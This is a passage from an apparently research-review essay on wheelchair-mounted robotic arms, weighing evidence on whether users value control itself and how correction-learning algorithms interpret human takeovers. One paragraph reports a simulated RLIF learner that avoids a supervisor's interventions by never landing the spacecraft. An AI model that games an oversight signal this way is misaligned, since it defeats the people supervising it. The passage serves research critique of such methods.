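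A 5 is hard to interpret. The participants had just used a system near the middle of the scale, and the study didn't give them a fully automatic arm or an ordinary manual one to compare it with. People with no firm opinion also tend to pick the middle of a scale.

They wanted to avoid full automation so they could stay independent of devices, and may have been worried about being helpless when the automation fails. This is also not quite a wish to steer, since a person with that worry might steer to stay in practice or might be satisfied with a reliable backup.

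Some participants wanted to be able to steer manually as well as follow the suggestions. But they had trouble keeping up with new suggestions, and others distrusted the arrows or missed the one they needed, so some might have been happy to follow better suggestions.

The project had begun with visits to people's homes. *The Importance of Participatory Design for the Development of Assistive Robotic Arms* (Baumeister, Gardo and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews with 15 people in Germany, ten of whom had spinal cord injuries. The researchers also observed them eating and drinking and looked at the aids they already used, according to *Recommendations for the Development of a Robotic Drinking and Eating Aid* (Pascher, Baumeister and colleagues, 2021).

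All 15 participants connected drinking with autonomy and privacy. They had to ask for every sip and found it exhausting to always have someone around. If they could drink without help, they could spend several hours a day alone again. Nanavati and colleagues, summarizing the interviews, add that participants worried that fully autonomous robots might fail and wanted to be in control of robotic aids at all times.

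These wishes don't all favour manual control. An arm that brings a drink by itself gives the user as much privacy as one they steer, and most of the participants could control only one or two directions of movement at a time. They may have wanted to drive the arm, or to decide when it moves and be able to stop it. An automatic arm with a good stop button could meet only the second wish.

The project's 2019 workshops revealed a different conflict over control. The 11 disabled participants were more willing to take risks with a robot if it gave them more privacy. Caregivers wanted to stay close by, and the assistants in particular did not trust the robot to be safe. The disabled participants wanted more say over who was in the room, which an automatic arm might give them sooner than one that takes months to master.

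Privacy also mattered to the people with ALS in *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm* (2024). Above all, they expected the arm to give them self-determination in tasks such as scratching themselves, wiping away saliva and putting on glasses. Of those who received an arm, 71% used it several times a day. This shows that people will put up with operating an arm when it gives them something they value, but the study did not compare manual with automatic control.

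### From preferences to corrections

These studies show that disabled users differ in how much they want to steer. The 2025 kitchen study gives the best evidence that some prefer to steer more even when a more automatic mode is faster and easier. But some people in the feeding study clearly wanted the robot to do the work, and the trade-fair participants wanted at least some help. No study was large enough to estimate how many people have each preference, or to show whether the same people would choose differently for eating and for fetching a remote control.

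Even if five out of 12 is a good estimate of the share of people who prefer manual control, it doesn't follow that five out of 12 corrections are attempts to get it. People who prefer to steer may choose the manual mode from the start, and then there is no robot plan for them to correct. Others may prefer the automatic mode but take over for the last few centimetres before the cup reaches their lips.

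None of these studies recorded why a participant made a particular correction. Kim and colleagues counted clicks, but an extra click in the automatic mode could mean the arm had missed the object or the participant wanted a different one. Goldau and colleagues counted how often participants switched from one suggested direction to another. A participant might switch because the suggestion was bad, they had misread the arrow, or they wanted to move the arm their own way.

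The researchers in Düsseldorf and Pittsburgh collected comments that participants made while they worked. Some of these comments may well explain a particular joystick movement, but neither team matched them to individual movements. The Düsseldorf team sorted them into general themes, and the Pittsburgh team used them mainly to illustrate the ratings.

Research in people's homes could fill this gap, though it tends to involve very few people. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) used a mix of common daily tasks and tasks that mattered personally to its main user. A Swiss team has published a plan for a broader study of people with tetraplegia, *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living* (2026), but no results yet. The team intends to log the use of a wheelchair-mounted arm and interview its users. If the logs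 show when someone took the controls, an interviewer could review them with that person soon afterwards and ask why.

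## Whether control is wanted for itself or for what it brings

Five of the 12 wheelchair users in the Pittsburgh kitchen study preferred the joystick to a shared mode that was, on average, faster and easier. It is tempting to conclude that they value control for its own sake. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Some users accept slower or harder operation to keep control of the arm.
2. Nothing else that they gain by keeping control explains this.
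3. Therefore, they value control itself.

Someone who values control itself wants it even when it brings them nothing further, as when a person insists on choosing between two desserts they like equally. For most people who steer a robot arm, control does bring other benefits. They can pick the target and catch mistakes, the arm moves as they expect, and they can take pride in the result and get better at driving. Any of these could be worth some extra time or effort, so users' willingness to accept it shows that they value control itself only if these other benefits have been ruled out.

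### What people gave up to keep control

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, compared two ways of helping someone steer an arm towards one of several objects. One method gives late help. It waits until the software is fairly confident which object the user wants, and only then blends in movements of its own. The other gives early help. It assigns each object a probability, updates the probabilities with every push of the joystick, and chooses the movement that minimises the expected remaining cost:

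expected cost = sum over all objects of (probability that the user wants the object × remaining cost of reaching it)

Suppose a cup and a block are both 30 centimetres ahead of the gripper, one slightly to the left and the other slightly to the right. Moving forward brings the gripper closer to both, so the early-help arm moves forward before it has identified which one the user wants. The late-help arm leaves this forward movement to the user.

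Ten people with experience in robotics used each method to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They had one joystick for horizontal movement and another for height, so they never had to switch modes. Early help was significantly faster and took significantly less joystick input, and the participants noticed that it was quicker. Yet they felt significantly less in control. When asked which method they preferred, on a scale from 1 (late help) to 7 (early help), their average answer was 2.9. This leans towards late help, but with ten people the difference from the neutral answer of 4 was not statistically significant.

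Javdani and colleagues were surprised, because earlier studies had found that people like whatever gets the task done faster, even if it gives them less control. They add that in the Florida study by Kim and colleagues, often cited for the opposite finding, the two modes took about the same time.

Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let 13 uninjured people and four men with spinal cord injuries choose how much help a robot arm gave them. Participants steered the arm towards a mug or a box, and in a second task moved a spoon into one of two bowls. They first tried the arm with no help and with minimum, medium and maximum help. Then they asked an operator for "more" or "a little less" until they were satisfied, which took about ten minutes on average.

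Each person did this once per task, for 34 rounds in total. In seven rounds, the level they chose was slower than maximum help by at least one standard error, and in 14 rounds it required more mode switches. Gopinath and colleagues infer that people were not simply trying to save time or effort. The counts are weak evidence for this, though, because each average came from only about three trials. Even if the chosen level and the maximum had been equally fast, chance would have produced a gap that large in roughly a quarter of the rounds, or about eight.

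The changes between the two tasks are more informative. The uninjured participants asked for less help on their second task and performed worse than on their first. The researchers had balanced the order of the tasks, so a harder second task can't explain the drop. The four injured participants asked for more help and became faster. If both groups valued control, the injured men may have given some up because steering without help took them much longer than it took the others. But four people are too few to say whether injured users in general would do the same.

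Collier and colleagues gave 24 participants a dial that set the assistance level α directly. The participants were recruited through a university, not because they needed an assistive arm. They used the dial while grasping a water bottle and a golf ball on a tee. The researchers told them that speed did not matter, which should have made steering more attractive. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials, around 1 in 20.3%, and 0 in only 4.7%.

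The dial started at 0.5 on every trial, so many participants may have left it there because they had no strong preference or were busy steering. Collier and colleagues mention both the starting value and the mental effort of using the dial. Participants chose full assistance in about four times as many trials as no assistance. Even with full assistance, they kept some control, since the arm moved only while they pushed the joystick. Still, a strong and widespread wish to steer should have led more of them to turn the dial to 0.

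So some people will accept less help than would make them fastest, at least when steering is fairly easy. The evidence is modest, and almost all of it comes from people who can pick up a cup with their own hands.

### Choosing the target

Javdani and colleagues' second experiment illustrates how a preference for steering can be a preference for something else. They recruited 23 able-bodied people to pick up bites of food with a fork held by an assistive arm. The participants used a two-direction joystick with three modes, which made steering much harder than in the grasping task. Each participant tried four methods, five times each, in varying order. The methods differed only in how the fork got into position above the food, after which the arm speared the bite and served it automatically.

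| Method | Who positioned the fork | Who chose among the three bites |
|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | The user | The user |
| Late help | The user, with help once the target was clear | The user |
| Early help | The user and the robot together from the start | The user |
| Full autonomy | The robot | The robot |

Full autonomy was significantly faster than every other method and required no steering. Participants still ranked direct teleoperation above it on average, though the difference was not significant. Someone could cite this ranking as evidence that people value control itself, since users seemed to prefer the slowest and most laborious method to the quickest.

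But in full autonomy, the software also chose the bite of food without asking. With the other three methods, participants named the bite they wanted before they began. One participant called full autonomy the fastest and easiest method but complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Javdani and colleagues report that many participants disliked full autonomy because they couldn't choose the bite.

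A person who wants the marshmallow has a practical reason to prefer the joystick. If the robot had asked which bite they wanted and then fetched it, they might have been happy to let it do all the steering. The experiment can't show whether they would have been, because no method combined the user's choice of bite with automatic movement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later used that combination in all their feeding modes and found that users had no clear preference for making more of the remaining decisions.

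The other rankings are also evidence against a strong preference for steering. Participants ranked early help significantly above late help, although they felt less in control with early help. With late help, the software's confidence in its prediction of the target was too low for it to assist 69% of the time, and users had to do the awkward part, turning the fork to point down, by themselves. One participant complained of having done most of the hard work. With early help, eight of the 22 participants whose data the researchers analysed never had to switch modes.

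In the easier grasping task, by contrast, people leaned towards late help. The two experiments suggest that people will give up some control to avoid tedious work but are less willing when the work is easy. This could be because they value control and weigh it against effort, or it could equally be because help has its own annoyances, which are worth putting up with only when it saves a lot of work.

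### Guarding against errors

People may also keep control because they expect the robot to make mistakes. In the feeding experiment it sometimes did, because the software located the food from a camera image and small errors could leave the fork slightly off target. Users who could still move the fork could correct this, which probably explains why early help had a slightly higher success rate than full autonomy (the difference was not significant).

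Users had to push against the robot to get the fork to the food, because the early-help method kept moving it back to where the software had estimated the food to be. Javdani and colleagues suggest that a robot should detect this kind of struggle and reduce its assistance. In a joystick recording, someone repeatedly pushing against the arm might look determined to have control, but these users may have only wanted the fork two centimetres to the left.

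However, steering did not generally prevent mistakes. Nineteen participants missed a bite at least once in direct teleoperation and eight did in full autonomy, although the average success rates of the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants explained their misses differently depending on the method. Five of the eight who had a miss in full autonomy said the algorithm had failed. Only two of the 19 who had one while steering commented on their own performance. The others said things like the system "seemed off for some reason", and individual participants blamed the joystick or their view of the plate.

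Someone who blames the robot for its misses and the joystick for their own will overestimate how much steering helps. They may then prefer to steer because they expect better results, which would explain a preference for slower operation even if they don't value control itself. But the comments came from questionnaires about each method, not about participants' skill, so people were likely to write more about the system than about themselves. With the two shared methods, users did not blame the algorithm for misses, so having some control over the steering may be enough to make people more forgiving.

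A 2013 study by Dragan and Srinivasa also connects control with errors. According to Collier and colleagues, it found that how strongly people wanted the robot to assist tended to depend on how accurately it predicted their goal and how complex the task seemed to them. Javdani and colleagues cite the same study as finding that people favour more assistance on difficult tasks, even though it leaves them with less control. The effect of difficulty fits either view, because even someone who wants control for itself may get tired of steering. The effect of accuracy is harder to explain if people want control for itself, since a robot that predicts the goal correctly takes over just as much of the movement as one that predicts it wrongly.

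Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people aged 18 to 34 to imagine having a robot at home. Participants read about eight household tasks and ranked four robots for each: one that worked by itself, one that learned from the user's demonstrations, one that a hired professional steered remotely, and one that the user steered remotely. The researchers excluded two tasks from the analysis because participants had found them confusing.

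For watering plants and bringing in the mail, participants mostly preferred the two robots that needed no one to steer them. For fetching prescribed medication or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they could steer themselves first, and the fully autonomous robot came last. "I only trust myself here," one person wrote. Preferences for feeding the dog and playing a board game with an ill mother fell in between. Participants again tended to want to steer the robot themselves, but some would rather have had a professional do it than a machine they had taught.

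People wanted much less control over the mail than over the medication. A wish to prevent harm explains this difference directly, and a wish for control for its own sake doesn't obviously explain it. But people may also care more about doing a task themselves when it matters more, as a parent may want to make a child's birthday cake even though a bakery would do it better. The survey can't settle which explanation is right, because the tasks that mattered most were also the ones in which a mistake would do the most harm. The participants also never used any of the robots.

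### Expecting one's own motion

A participant in the grasping experiment said of the early-help arm, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." The participant may have been objecting to surprises, although the remark sounds like an objection to losing control. Another participant complained that the arm did unexpected things and caused unplanned motion.

Surprise is a separate problem from loss of control. A train passenger has no control over the route but is rarely surprised by it. If robot arms bother people only because they are unpredictable, an arm that showed its planned path in advance, or always took the same one, would no longer bother them, but people who want to steer the arm would still want to.

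Two survey questions from the grasping experiment help to separate these possibilities. Participants felt much less in control with early help than with late help, but their answers differed less on whether the robot did what they wanted. Javdani and colleagues suggest that, for some users, the arm moved as they wished without making them feel in control. This resembles the case in the counterfactual test, where the robot is on the right path but the user feels that something is missing.

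For others, the path was probably wrong. People who preferred late help often pushed against the early-help arm. The researchers plotted the movements of one of these participants and found that the pushes sometimes opposed even the help the robot would have given if it had known the target from the start. Better guesses about the target would not have solved this user's problem, because the robot's way of approaching the object differed from theirs. By contrast, a participant who preferred early help let the robot do most of the moving and never pushed the joystick along one of the three directions.

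Collier and colleagues' results are open to a similar doubt. In the part of their study where sense of agency fell as α rose, the researchers set the level without telling participants what it was. When the arm failed to follow the joystick, participants lost some control and were also surprised, and the study can't show which lowered their scores. Telling people the level in advance would remove much of the surprise without changing the loss of control.

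The researchers also found that participants who reported more agency had moved the gripper along longer paths (r = 0.52). Less assistance makes people feel more in control and also makes their paths less direct, so agency and path length would rise together even if nobody thought more agency was worth a longer path. The correlation was also far from perfect. In some trials with a lot of assistance, the path was close to the shortest possible and agency was still above the middle of the scale.

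People can also feel less in control without minding it. In the feeding experiment, people felt less in control with each increase in automation, with significant differences between every pair of methods, but they did not rank the methods in the same order. So even an accurate measure of how much control people feel they have can't show how much they want.

### Pride and practice

One participant in the feeding experiment wrote that full autonomy "made me feel inadequate". The robot had just done quickly what the participant had struggled to do with a joystick. The reaction has little to do with the target, the risk of errors or surprise. Someone who feels this way may prefer a slower method because the result is then their own work.

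Pride of this kind gives people a reason to want control, but only for what control brings. If pride were the only reason, people would lose interest in steering once it stopped being an achievement. Most adults take little pride in lifting a fork by hand, and someone who has steered a robot arm for five years might feel the same about using the joystick.

A single remark by an able-bodied volunteer is weak evidence of how common the feeling is. A person who has to ask a caregiver for every sip might feel inadequate when asking, and proud of a robot that makes asking unnecessary. Or they might feel that the robot is one more helper doing things for them. The feeding experiment doesn't favour either guess.

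People who don't yet understand a helpful robot may prefer a simpler one because they know what it will do. One participant in the grasping experiment disliked early help at first, then came to prefer it slightly, and thought more experience might strengthen the preference. In the feeding experiment, everyone began with five minutes of direct teleoperation but got no such practice with the other methods, which may have raised direct teleoperation's ranking.

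People may also steer because they want to get better at it. This could explain why the uninjured participants in Gopinath and colleagues' study reduced the help on their second task. They had become more skilled and may have wanted to see what they could do. The researchers didn't ask about this, and people who would never use the arm again had little reason to practise except enjoyment.

### Paying to decide

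None of these robot studies varied only who was in control. Economists have come closer to doing so by asking people to pay for control that should bring them little or no other benefit.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method to separate the value of having the right to decide from the benefits that the right brings. A large majority of their participants valued the right beyond those benefits. The holder of the right could decide how much effort to put into choosing a project, and the outcome also affected other people. Participants may therefore have valued power over others as well as control over their own affairs, and only control over their own affairs is much like moving one's own cup.

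Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in the working-paper version of *The Control Premium*, tested control over a person's own earnings. They paired participants, mostly students, and gave each partner a different ten-question quiz. Before the quiz, each person looked at all 20 questions for 15 seconds each. They estimated the probability that they would answer their own questions correctly and that their partner would answer the others correctly. The payment rules rewarded honest estimates.

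Participants then made a series of bets. In each, they chose whether to win $20 for correctly answering one of their own questions or for their partner correctly answering one of theirs. The screen showed the two probabilities the participant had given earlier. Suppose someone had estimated 60% for their own question and 65% for their partner's. Betting on themselves would have an expected value of $12, and betting on their partner $13, so they would give up an expected $1 by betting on themselves.

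This design accounts for overconfidence, which the robot studies leave open as an explanation. An overconfident person bets on themselves because they think they are more likely to be right, just as an overconfident user steers the arm because they expect to do it better. The researchers already had the participants' own estimates, so they could count only the bets that overconfidence didn't explain.

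In the published version of *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions, when doing so in 56.4% would have maximised their expected earnings. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control of the outcome. The gap was smaller in the main conditions of the working paper, where participants bet on themselves in 59.9% of decisions and, based on their estimates, would have maximised their expected earnings by doing so in 56.3%.

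People's preferences also varied widely. In the working paper, 69 participants made choices that were consistent with a fixed price for control. By the stricter of two calculations of that price, 18 would pay to bet on themselves, six would pay to avoid it, and 45 would do neither. Many of those 45 still bet on themselves whenever both bets were equally likely to win and the choice cost them nothing.

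The quiz experiment rules out overconfidence, but people may still want to bet on themselves partly out of pride in being right. Someone who wins such a bet has earned the money by answering a hard question, while someone who wins a bet on a partner has only been lucky in their partner.

In *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) removed skill from the decision. They first had each participant make ten choices between pairs of lotteries, adjusting the top prize of one lottery after each choice, to estimate which two lotteries that participant would find equally attractive. They then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between those two instead of leaving the choice to another person.

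If someone likes two lotteries equally, choosing between them can't get them a better one. The choice also takes no skill, so there is little to be proud of. Anyone who pays to choose must want to be the one who chooses, unless the estimate of how much they like each lottery is off. The researchers checked for such errors and found them too small to explain the payments.

Of 1,422 people recruited online, 53.8% would pay something to choose for themselves, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose. On average, choosing was worth 5.2% of the total value that participants got from the decision. These results are the best evidence that some people value control itself, but they also show that more than a quarter would rather not have it, at least when the choice is between lotteries. The participant in the feeding study who disliked being asked about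 every step probably had a similar preference.

### From lotteries to a robot arm

The economic experiments make it plausible that some arm users value control itself, but they can't show how many do or how much. Participants bought the right to decide or the chance to rely on their own answers, but none bought the right to carry out a movement. A user who picks the drink and lets the robot bring it has kept the kind of control that Freundt and colleagues measured. The quiz is somewhat closer to steering because the outcome depends on the participant's own performance, but answering a logic question doesn't require working a joystick for several minutes.

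Yang and colleagues' survey also suggests that people can feel in control of a robot without steering it. On a five-point scale, their statistical model predicts a sense of agency of 3.4 for a robot the user steers, 2.5 for one the user has taught, and 1.5 for one the manufacturer programmed. The user-taught robot moves by itself but does what the user showed it. However, participants also read that the user could take over the user-taught robot with a controller, and that the manufacturer-programmed one might start chores without being told. They may have been responding to the controller as much as to the teaching.

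It also matters who or what takes over when the user gives up control. When Freundt and colleagues replaced the other person with a coin toss, the average amount that people would pay to choose for themselves fell by half, though 46.7% would still pay something. So some of the payments in the main experiment were for keeping another person from deciding. Someone who thinks of a robot as a tool may mind its decisions as little as a coin toss, but someone who feels that it has a mind may react more as they would to another person.

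Even a small amount of influence may satisfy some people. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly change the result. If arm users are similar, some might be content to choose the speed or nudge the cup at the end. The comparison is loose, though, because adjusting a forecast on paper is different from correcting an arm that is moving near the user's face.

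The sacrifices are also very different. Participants in the economic experiments gave up a modest share of a small prize, once, in a session they had volunteered for. Money and time are hard to compare, but few people who valued control at 5% or even 15% of the outcome would spend 45 minutes steering one piece of fruit to their mouth, which is how long a participant in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study expected to need. They might well steer the last few centimetres, or fetch the remote control themselves when they are in no hurry.

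Researchers could test this directly by adapting the lottery experiment. They would find two paths that a user considers equally good, then let the user choose between steering one and having the robot follow the other. The user would see the robot's path in advance and already know how reliable the robot is. By slowing one option or the other, researchers could measure how many seconds the user would give up to steer or to avoid steering. In a second version, the robot would always move the arm and the user would give up time only to pick the path, which would measure the value of deciding apart from the value of steering. Pride and practice would still be mixed in with the value of steering, though repeating the test after some months of daily use might show how much of that value was novelty.

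Even if hardly anyone valued steering for itself, people would still correct the arm to have control, because they want practice or pride, which a robot can't give them by following a better path.

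## How learning algorithms read a correction

A robot that learns from corrections must change its behaviour in response to each push of the joystick. Some algorithms use the push to change how the robot scores paths. Others treat the moment when the person takes over as evidence that the person disapproved of what the robot was doing.

### Scoring paths

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that carries a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. A person sees that the mug would break if it fell from that height, and pushes the arm down. Robots at the time typically gave way to such a push and went back to their original path when the person let go, so the person had to keep pushing. The paper proposes that the robot treat the push as evidence that it had been scoring paths wrongly. *Physical Interaction as Communication*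 (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) develops the method further.

The robot gives every possible path a cost:

cost of a path = θ₁ × Φ₁ + θ₂ × Φ₂ + …

Each Φ (phi) is a feature of the path, added up from start to finish, such as its length, its height above the table or its closeness to the person's face. Each θ (theta) is a cost weight, which sets how much that feature counts. The robot follows the path with the lowest total. The designer chooses the features in advance, and the method supposes that the person has their own weights in mind, which the robot has to infer. (Both papers write the formula as a reward to maximise, which only flips the signs.)

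### From a push to new weights

A push lasts a moment, but the robot scores whole paths. The software therefore begins by estimating the path that the person wanted:

corrected path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

U has one entry for each moment of the movement. The entry for the moment of the push is the push itself, and all the others are zero. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly over the moments before and after, and μ (mu) sets how far the path bends. The start and end of the path stay fixed. If the person pushes the arm left halfway to the mouth, the new path bulges left but still ends at the mouth, even if the person wanted the arm to go to the tray.

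The next step connects this path to the person's weights. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use a rule of this form:

P(corrected path | θ) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the corrected path)

The left side is the probability that a person with weights θ would ask for this path. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is e raised to the power x. So the lower a path's cost under the person's own weights, the more likely they are to ask for it. β (beta) sets how reliably people pick low-cost paths.

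The robot then looks for weights that make the corrected path as cheap as possible compared with the planned one, without moving too far from its old weights. The answer is a short update rule:

new θ = old θ − η × (Φ of the corrected path − Φ of the planned path)

The step size η (eta) sets how much a single correction can change the weights. If the corrected path has less of some feature than the planned path, the algorithm raises that feature's weight, and the robot avoids the feature more from then on.

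Suppose the robot with the cup scores only two features, each from 0 to 1, and η is 1. The user pushes the arm left, which makes the path slightly longer and moves the cup farther from the face.

| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Difference | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Closeness to the face | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

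With the old weights, the planned path scored 0.50 and the corrected path 0.51, where lower is better, so the robot chose the planned path. With the new weights they score 0.58 and 0.55, so the robot now keeps the cup further from the face for the rest of the movement, and on later deliveries too if it saves the weights. The calculation doesn't include why the user pushed, so someone who pushed left only to start steering would get the same new weights as someone who found the cup too close.

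If that user had steered exactly along the planned path, the two sets of features would have matched and the weights would have stayed the same. But few people could do this with a joystick, particularly if they had to change modes on the way.

The weight on length also fell, although the user probably didn't want a longer path. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. Their remedy is to update only the weight of the feature that changed most, in this case closeness to the face. They tested it with a simulated person who wanted the cup nearer the table but tended to pull it towards their body by accident. This person corrected the robot at an average of 5.24 moments per task when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. The remedy removes side effects of a correction, but it still assumes that the person wanted to change one of the features.

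Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original method on a JACO arm with ten people from Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. The robot carried a cup and had to keep it upright, low or away from a laptop. Participants needed significantly less force and less time to correct the learning robot than one that gave way and then returned to its old path. They also rated the learning robot much higher for understanding how they wanted the task done (5.1 against 1.7 on a seven-point scale). However, the researchers gave the robot the wrong weights at the start of every task, so every correction had a wrong path to correct. They also showed participants the right path and told them to get the robot to follow it with as little pushing as possible.

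### What β can express

If β is 0, the cost of a path has no effect on what the person does, and the robot treats every push as random. As β grows, the robot predicts that people will come closer to the best path. If someone chooses between two paths whose costs differ by 0.1 by their own weights, they pick the lower-cost path 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when it is 10 and more than 99% when it is 50.

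Bajcsy and colleagues leave out β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. Including it in their derivation makes the step size β times the variance of the robot's initial belief about the weights. The higher β is, the more the robot changes its weights after each push, and at 0 it never changes them.

β describes how much a push reveals about the path, so a low β is right for a spasm, which reveals nothing about it. A low β would also stop the robot from learning a false lesson about the path from someone who only wants to steer. But that person moved the joystick on purpose and wants the robot to hand over control, and a robot that treats the push as noise has no basis for handing it over. No value of β represents a deliberate push about something other than the path, even when the robot estimates β from the correction itself, as Bobu and colleagues' robot does.

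### Learning from takeovers

A joystick user often takes over the arm, drives it for a while and hands control back. Algorithms that learn from interventions use recordings of these episodes to change the robot's policy directly, usually without cost weights. They can use the moment of the takeover, what the person did afterwards and the stretches when the person did nothing.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) and other recent papers describe how the best-known methods use these recordings. HG-DAgger (2019) lets the person decide when to take over and trains the robot to copy what they do. Sirius (2023) also trains the robot to copy the person, but weights parts of the recording differently, on the theory that a takeover shows a loss of trust. RLIF (2024), which doesn't assume that the person controls the robot well, penalizes the robot whenever a takeover begins, and the robot learns to avoid the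 penalty.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, also use the time when nobody intervenes. They argue that if a person could have taken over and chose not to, the robot's actions were already good enough. Their model gives the probability of a takeover at each moment:

P(takeover) = F(value of the person's own action − value they expect from the robot's action − c)

The value of an action measures how well the task should go after it. F is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant c stands for the effort of taking over. If c is 1 and the person's action is worth 2 more than the robot's, the probability is 84%. If both actions are equally good, it is 16%.

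In this model, people decide whether to take over based on what they expect the robot to do. The model can therefore describe distrustful users, such as someone who takes over because they wrongly think the arm is about to spill the water. It could also describe a user who likes to steer. With c at −1, the probability of a takeover is 84% when both actions are equally good, as if taking over were a benefit. But Korkmaz and Bıyık define c as an effort, and in their simulations they set it so that takeovers filled less than 30% of the time.

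The effort also affects how much approval the robot can infer from inaction. c is large for a user who needs several seconds and a sip-and-puff tube to take over, so they may let a mediocre movement pass because stopping it isn't worth the effort.

### What the methods of 2026 relax

Much of the work published in 2026 no longer treats the person's driving as a good example to copy. *ROVE* (2026) trains a humanoid robot whose operator takes over by wearing a headset and moving their own body. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the hand back when they first took control. The method therefore separates this period of adjustment from the recovery that follows, and learns to favour the movements that led to progress. HG-DAgger, which copied everything, produced a worse policy than training only on ordinary demonstrations. Someone who takes over a wheelchair-mounted arm in the wrong joystick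 mode might go through a similar adjustment.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) treats the person's actions as a hint about what to try. The robot gets a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, on top of its reward for completing the task. As takeovers become rarer, so do the bonuses, and the robot can settle on a method the person never showed it. This requires a separate signal of success, such as a camera that detects a pen in a bowl. A robot has no equally simple way to detect whether it brought a drink the way its user likes.

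*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) assumes only that the corrected path is better than the part of the robot's path it replaced, not that it is the best possible. The method also learns from the moments before a takeover, assuming that each was a little worse than the one before. With 876 corrections from 120 people, the method used these comparisons to infer fairly accurately where the robot should have put an object. But if someone took over because they wanted to steer, the robot's movement may not have been getting worse, and the person's path may be no better than the robot's.

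Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, question whether avoiding takeovers is a good goal. In one of their simulations, a supervisor stopped a spacecraft whenever it came down too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. Their own method, RIFT, did land the spacecraft. It also penalises takeovers, but adds a penalty for departing from the policy the robot started with.

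These two methods would respond differently to a user who takes over equally often whatever the robot does. Because no action would reduce the number of takeovers, RLIF would drift towards random movement, while RIFT would keep the original policy, which is the right response to such a user. But few users would take over so evenly. Someone who always takes over just before the cup reaches their lips would push both methods towards keeping the cup away from the mouth.

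The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that recordings of takeovers include the purpose of each correction. In its example of a robot washing a cup, an operator might take over to keep the cup from being dropped, to reposition it or to finish the wash, and the robot should learn something different from each. All three purposes concern how the task is going, so a correction by an operator who simply wanted to wash the cup themselves would need another label.

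### The assumption behind both families

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions that algorithms of this kind share: that people correct a robot only when it is about to make a mistake, that they can tell accurately when that is, and that they balance the precision of a correction against the effort it takes.

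The mathematics assumes that a correction means the robot has made a mistake. Bajcsy and colleagues write that if the robot knew the right weights, "the person would never need to intervene". Their model also penalizes the person for the force of a push, so someone who is happy with the path is worse off for touching the arm. A person who wants to assert control would correct the robot even if it had the right weights, but in this model such a correction can only be an error. The robot will treat it as evidence of a fault in its path.

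The 2026 methods that relax this assumption keep most of it. They allow for clumsy control and for takeovers that reveal little about what the robot should have done instead. But they still treat a takeover as a sign that the robot was failing, had stopped making progress or was doing something the person found unacceptable.

### Do people step in only when the robot is wrong?

Wang and colleagues tested the assumptions with 60 people, each of whom supervised a Kinova arm as it tried to put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes. Half had a competent robot, which was on course to succeed in 75% of trials, and half had an incompetent one, on course to succeed in 25%. Participants could grab the arm at any point and guide it elsewhere.

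| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary corrections (share of trials on course to succeed that people corrected) | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Missed corrections (share of trials on course to fail that people left alone) | 2.8% | 11.3% |

Both differences were statistically significant, but the researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to trust the competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and stepped in at the slightest sign of trouble, but gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. People also corrected the competent robot earlier in its movement, unless its motion was deliberately misleading.

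Tiredness is a less likely explanation for the missed corrections. People with the incompetent robot did miss three times as many, but participants overall missed more in the first half of the session than in the second.

Judging by the averages, a correction is less reliable evidence of a mistake when the robot is more competent. Participants with the competent robot averaged about five unnecessary corrections and between 15 and 16 necessary ones, so more than a fifth of their corrections had no failure to prevent. With the incompetent robot, the share was below 1%. The share was higher with the competent robot partly because people made unnecessary corrections at a higher rate and partly because the robot failed less often, leaving fewer failures to correct. However, participants varied so much that Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in this share between the groups.

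Wang and colleagues consider an unnecessary correction less harmful than a missed one, because the person still guides the shape to the right hole. That is true if the robot is learning where to put things. But a robot that updates cost weights also learns from the route, so it would change its weights after an unnecessary correction just as it would after a necessary one.

An "unnecessary" correction here means only that the shape would have ended up in the right hole without it. Some of these corrections may have been attempts to take control, since people with the competent robot had less to do and may have wanted to join in. But a participant may also have misjudged where the arm was going or disliked its route. The rate of unnecessary corrections had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across participants, so some must have made many more than others. The study doesn't show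 what set them apart.

### How good the corrections were

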